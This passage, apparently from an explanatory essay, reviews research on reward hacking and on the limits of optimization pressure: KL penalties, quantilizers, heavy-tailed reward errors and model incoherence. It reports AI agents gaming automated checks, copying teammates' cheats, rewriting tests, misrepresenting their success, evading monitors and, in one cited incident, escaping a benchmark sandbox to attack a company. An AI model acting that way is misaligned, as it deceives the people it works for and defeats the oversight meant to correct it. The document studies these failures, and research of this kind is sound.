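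METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more concerned if later models show far fewer such faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Taken too far, this reasoning would make both high and low rates bad news. Avoiding that problem requires evidence other than the rate itself, such as whether it changes when the signs that the model is being tested change. By that standard, Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra is encouraging but incomplete.

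### Agents that copy a teammate's shortcut

Most of these tests give one agent one task. Companies increasingly run agents in teams that can see each other's work, where copying can spread a shortcut that few agents would have found alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

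When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record held any examples to copy. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate get away with it, and 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat cheated too.

In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

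Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Suppose that agents work one after another, and that each has a 2% chance of cheating if no earlier agent has cheated and a 94% chance otherwise. On average, about 18% of agents would cheat in a team of 20 and 54% in a team of 100, whereas an evaluation of single agents would measure 2%. This is only a rough illustration, because the 2% and 94% come from different experiments.

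This is the same process as in the invented example of a thousand people who compare scores and copy the best, except that these agents copied the method as well as the outcome. Copying raises the total amount of cheating without making any agent search harder. Vaid's experiments had no human teams, so they don't show whether people would copy less.

### How often a system exploits a metric, and how much harm each exploit does

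The rate at which a system cheats doesn't measure how much harm each instance does. A system's expected harm per run is the share of runs in which it exploits the metric multiplied by the average harm when it does. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra would still be more dangerous if its exploits were, on average, more than 80 times as harmful as Gemini's. There is no evidence that they are, but the rates alone can't rule it out.

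AISI, METR, Gray Swan, Kouremetis, peralice and Vaid all measure how often cheating occurs. The training experiments measure something closer to harm, because they track the average true reward, which falls further if exploits become either more common or worse. Sahoo and Shenk, for instance, could see both that the proxy had risen and that answers had disappeared. But the harm in these experiments consists of lower scores on test questions or in small simulations. The training experiments also vary the optimization pressure on a single system. The cheating rates compare models or instructions at whatever level of effort the test allows, so they can't show how harm grows as one model searches harder.

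AISI warns that harm could rise even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find exploits that are harder to detect and more damaging. Some evidence supports this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that several sources have seen exploits become more complex and involve more steps. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages in search of ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. An episode like this would count the same in a cheating rate as an agent hard-coding the answer to a practice exercise.

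Collections of incidents provide more evidence about severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79% of them, significant in 17.1% and severe in 3.4%. Only 6.0% of the reports concern reward hacking, while 43.4% concern overeagerness, the largest category. Nobody has verified the reports. People are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that quietly weakened a test, so the percentages describe what users noticed and complained about.

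METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more selective, listing 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case on how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it did to conceal this, and 25 cases involve both. The list shows how bad individual cases can be, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur, because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident.

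The frequency and severity of reward hacking may also be linked. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks with exploits ranging from minor to seriously harmful. A model trained to use the minor exploits then used the serious ones much more often than before. A high rate of cheating on tasks where it does little harm might therefore be a warning about more harmful cheating, at least if the model learned to cheat in training. But a low rate wouldn't necessarily be reassuring, since a model could treat the two kinds of task differently.

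The closest thing to a combined measurement is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work and counted only severe cases. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded a monitor in about 2%. At that rate, someone who starts ten sessions a day would meet a severe misrepresentation about once a working week. These categories are broader than exploiting a metric, and the study doesn't measure how much harm each case caused. But because the sessions were real use, the figures are less likely to depend on whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

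## What limits the pressure AI systems apply

Some of the strongest models in these tests rarely cheated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems push every score as high as they can. The argument's third premise is only that AI training and search *can* push much harder than people do. In practice, developers choose to limit this pressure in some ways, and other limits come from how training works or from how erratically the trained systems behave.

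### The price of leaving the base policy

The most direct limit is the KL penalty. With it, training tries to maximize

$$\text{expected score} - \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained policy} \,\|\, \text{base policy})$$

where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the base policy. This is the earlier formula for optimization pressure with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, so a lower price means more pressure. Without the penalty, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, training can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

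The base policy learned to write largely from human text, so the penalty indirectly imposes some human restraint. People rarely write strings of rare tokens, and neither does the base policy. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one half takes a KL divergence of 9.7 nats, while raising it from 1% to one half takes only 1.6. The penalty therefore protects much better against exploits the base policy rarely produces than against common ones. In a small numerical model by Wahi, the answer with the most inflated proxy score was already common. An optimizer with a tight limit on its changes reached a proxy score of 0.87, while the true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

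The KL penalty can also stabilize training, which gives developers a reason to keep it even if they aren't worried about bad proxies. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a trillion-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty, its outputs lost their variety and the reward eventually crashed. Training stayed stable when the penalty was included. But a penalty high enough to keep training stable may be much too low to keep the proxy reliable. A stable run can also continue for longer, so in this case the penalty helps developers optimize the proxy harder.

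The base policy doesn't have to stay fixed either. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically resets it to the current policy. This prevents sudden moves but does not limit the total distance from the original policy. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and each stage can move up to half a nat from its starting policy, enough to raise the average score by one standard deviation. Ten stages can then raise it by ten standard deviations and end 50 nats from the original policy.

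Early stopping is a simpler limit, in which developers end training before the system finds the proxy's worst errors. The proxy score keeps rising, so it doesn't show developers when to stop. They need fresh judgements of the true goal, or a rule such as the one from Aouad and colleagues, who tie the KL budget to the amount of preference data. Developers may also have little time to act. In the invented training run described earlier, the exploit went from 10% to 90% of answers in about 14 steps.

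### When a tiny KL divergence buys an enormous score

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average score from the reward model while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and doing no better than the base policy on the true goal.

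Such a policy very occasionally gives a worthless answer with an enormous score. If the answer scores $t$ and the policy gives it with probability $10/t$, the answer adds ten points to the average score whatever $t$ is. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rarely the base policy gives that answer. The table compares a heavy-tailed base policy, which gives it with probability $1/t^3$, with a light-tailed one, which gives it with probability $e^{-t}$.

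| Score of the worthless answer | How often the system gives it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Gaining ten extra points always takes about 10 nats with the light tail. With the heavy tail, it takes fewer and fewer nats as the answer becomes more extreme, so no value of $\beta$ rules the trick out.

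"Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing. In the last row, users would get a worthless answer once in every 100,000 times, and the harm would depend on the answer. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, in which case the true value might rise as well.

Researchers tested two openly available reward models for heavy tails. One, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched directly for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. If scores followed a bell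 curve, the same divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations.

This is fair evidence that heavy tails were not a practical problem for these reward models. However, 16,000 samples show little about one-in-a-million answers, and the search covered only a tiny share of the possible strings. A reward that can only be 0 or 1, such as an automatic check on a maths answer, has no tail, so it cannot fail in this way.

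Light tails don't guarantee safety, however, because the proof of good outcomes also requires errors to be independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is perfectly accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers, because noise can raise a score further than real quality can. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why Gao's team saw the true reward fall under strong optimization.

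### Imitating people is not the same as being restrained like them

The KL penalty has another weakness in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a base policy only predicts what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible predictor is unsure, so it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1%, an agent that always takes that action has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the base policy, even though its divergence from the people's own behavior is infinite.

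Cohen and colleagues prove that this uncertainty lets an agent escape the limit with only a small penalty. The agent can behave normally until some simple event happens for the first time, then pursue its reward almost perfectly from then on. The penalty depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that can describe the event and the goal, not on how careful the people were. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

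The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. To test the idea in practice, the researchers trained a system with a penalty for departing from its base policy, the real language model Mixtral. The system exploited Mixtral's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour, and the researchers call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the base policy with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. In its exact form, this imitator also needs far too much computation to build.

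### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits the average change in behaviour, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the things a person might do, by proxy score. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how likely each action was in the base distribution.

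A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ samples from the top 1% of the base distribution, as ranked by the proxy, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in that distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the base distribution, whichever actions the proxy misjudges. If the base distribution is human behavior and a person would cause some disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would cause it at most once in 10,000.

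The invented pool with one exploit in 10,000 shows what different values of $q$ achieve.

| Fraction kept ($q$) | Cap on expected harm | Chance of an exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times the base level | 0.1% | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1% | 2.54 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 10% | 2.06 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 100% | −10 |

At $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer is 4.6 nats from the base distribution and picks an exploit 1% of the time. The agent with a KL penalty described earlier moved 4.8 nats in the same pool and picked an exploit 57% of the time. Like this quantilizer, best-of-100 never makes an answer more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, but its expected true value is slightly lower, at 2.38.

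The cap limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If people would cause one disaster per million decisions, an agent that makes a million decisions a day could still cause 100 disasters a day. The cap also weakens over a sequence of decisions. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes ten decisions in a row, a harmful sequence can become $100^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the cap gives no protection. Ranking complete plans would restore the cap of 100, but the system would then need to compare something like a hundred full plans for each one it carried out.

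A system designed to seek only a good-enough result might build another system that maximizes the score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. That argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because it has become ordinary for people to hand tasks to powerful AI agents.

### One bit per episode

Training may also give a model little information about what its developers want. Much of it uses policy-gradient methods, which reinforce attempts that earn more reward than average. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman, who co-authored the 2022 overoptimization experiments, estimated how much information a model can gain from each attempt, or episode. The model generates the attempt itself, so only the reward gives it new information about the goal. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most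 one bit, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long.

In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so it received at most 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes) of information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most two-thirds of a megabyte. The estimate implies that training should need to adjust very little of the model, and changing about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model did work as well as changing all of them.

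A model graded pass or fail gets at most one bit of information from each attempt. If it passes 1% of the time, an average attempt provides only 0.08 bits, and if it never passes, it learns nothing. This limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since a system that learned to predict its surroundings could get much more from each attempt.

Over many episodes, however, the ceiling of 5.3 million bits is about 400,000 times the 13.3 bits needed to pick out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers. A small amount of information can also change behaviour a lot. "Write longer answers" is a very short instruction, but following it changes every answer. The limit should make it hard for training to install an elaborate new set of aims, but do little to stop it from amplifying a simple exploit.

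A tighter limit is that training cannot reward what the model never tries, as the experiments with planted exploits showed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, a method that learns only from final outcomes may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the base model. If the base policy produces a trick once in a billion attempts, 5.3 million episodes will probably never include it. But this protection depends on how developers give out rewards. A trick that takes ten steps, each with a one-in-eight chance, is about a one-in-a-billion event, but if every step earns its own reward, the model can learn the steps one at a time.

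If each attempt yields only about one bit of information, reinforcement learning should be too inefficient to work, since an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this puzzle. Reinforcement learning may work partly because the base model can already do most of what training rewards, so training only has to select those behaviors.

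### How far current training moves a model

Findings from two papers fit that explanation. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Even without a KL penalty, the two versions gave almost the same next-token probabilities at most positions in an answer, often more than 80% and sometimes more than 98%. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the differences were largest at the start of a response and fell sharply afterwards.

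But a few changed tokens can redirect a whole answer. These comparisons give both models the same preceding text, so once the trained model opens in an unusual way, the base model would continue from that opening much as the trained model does. When researchers made the base model Qwen3-14B begin with a particular opening, reinforcement learning then added little to its accuracy on maths problems. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that replacing tokens at a few positions was enough to recover the trained model's accuracy.

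A sparse change can also be large in total. If training alters 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer by one nat each, the whole answer moves 20 nats. Best-of-n would need more than a billion samples to move that far.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training with a KL penalty as redistributing probability within what the model learned from its original text. If that is right, today's training mostly selects among things the model could already do, which limits how alien the results can be. A model that stays close to human text can still learn to cheat more often, because people have written a great deal about cheating. Training methods with looser constraints also spread their changes over more tokens. Outsiders cannot compare the strongest commercial models before and after this training, because their developers do not release the base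 versions.

### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Even very strong training pressure does not necessarily produce a system that seeks a high score. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Turner doubts that policy-gradient training will normally produce such an agent.

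Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself. But training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, so the robot has no particular motive to do so.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not favor agents that seek reward over agents that seek something that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that care mainly about doing so.

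Turner's argument doesn't cover every kind of system. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner also acknowledged that he had not analysed the case where training starts from a language model. This gap is significant because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and AI systems that seek them, so further training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present.

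If Turner is right, an agent is less likely to take control of its own reward and defend it against people. More common failures remain possible. For example, a coding agent that learned to make tests pass may rewrite the tests even if it doesn't pursue reward itself, because passing tests is one of the things that always accompanied reward.

### Systematic and erratic failures

An optimizer also has to keep pushing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether AI systems do this when they fail, by splitting their errors into two parts:

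$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

If a darts player's throws all land 3 cm left of the target, the error is all bias. If they scatter evenly around it, the error is all variance. The researchers gave models each question at least 30 times and calculated incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions and real programming problems.

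The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions don't fully explain this, because among answers to the same question, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were equally or more incoherent, though the trend was quite noisy. In another experiment, researchers trained small models to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step. Larger versions reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

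A model can become less erratic overall even as its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, rises. If a better model cuts squared bias from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 20, its total error falls by three-quarters, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

The study is also weakest on flawed objectives, the kind of failure that matters most here, because Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a seriously flawed one. They worry that bias from a flawed objective would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more accurately. Their results therefore count against the idea that capable models tend to develop strange goals and pursue them consistently, but give little reassurance about a model trained on a bad proxy.

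An erratic model can also be part of a strong optimizer. If a company runs it 1,000 times and keeps the output with the highest proxy score, that score tends to exceed the average by more when the scores vary more. If the scores follow a bell curve, doubling their spread doubles this gap on average.

### Longer searches and looser limits

Limits on training do not restrict the pressure a system applies when it is later put to work, and agents now work on a task for hours. Working longer does not necessarily make them less coherent. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, but an agent often can't undo an action in the world and try again.

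Developers also gain by loosening the limits because, as Marklund and colleagues note, constraining an AI system reduces the value it can produce as well as the risk. Their Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some safe level of pressure exists, but not that a developer will stop there. In the quantilizer example, tightening the selection from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average true value from 1.74 to 2.54. That improvement would tempt a developer to try the top 0.1%, where the average falls only to 2.06 but one choice in ten is an exploit. The benefits of more pressure tend to appear quickly in tests and sales, while the worst harms may be rare and fall on other people.

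### Restraint that someone else controls

Some of these limits resemble human ones. A model that rarely departs from human text has something like habits, and one that never finds a clever exploit has something like limited ingenuity. Erratic behaviour over a long task is a little like distraction. Developers did not create these limits on purpose, and they have reasons to weaken them because customers want inventive, reliable agents. The limits are less like shame or conscience, because a KL penalty discourages unusual behaviour whether it is a dishonest trick or an unusually good answer.

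Developers can change the size of the penalty, the stopping point, the fraction a quantilizer keeps and the number of attempts. They can weaken the penalty by editing one number, its coefficient $\beta$, but a walker with sore knees can't switch off the pain to reach a higher step count. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were far less honest when they set a machine's aims with a dial than when they reported die rolls themselves. Choosing $\beta$ is much more like setting that dial than reporting a die roll.
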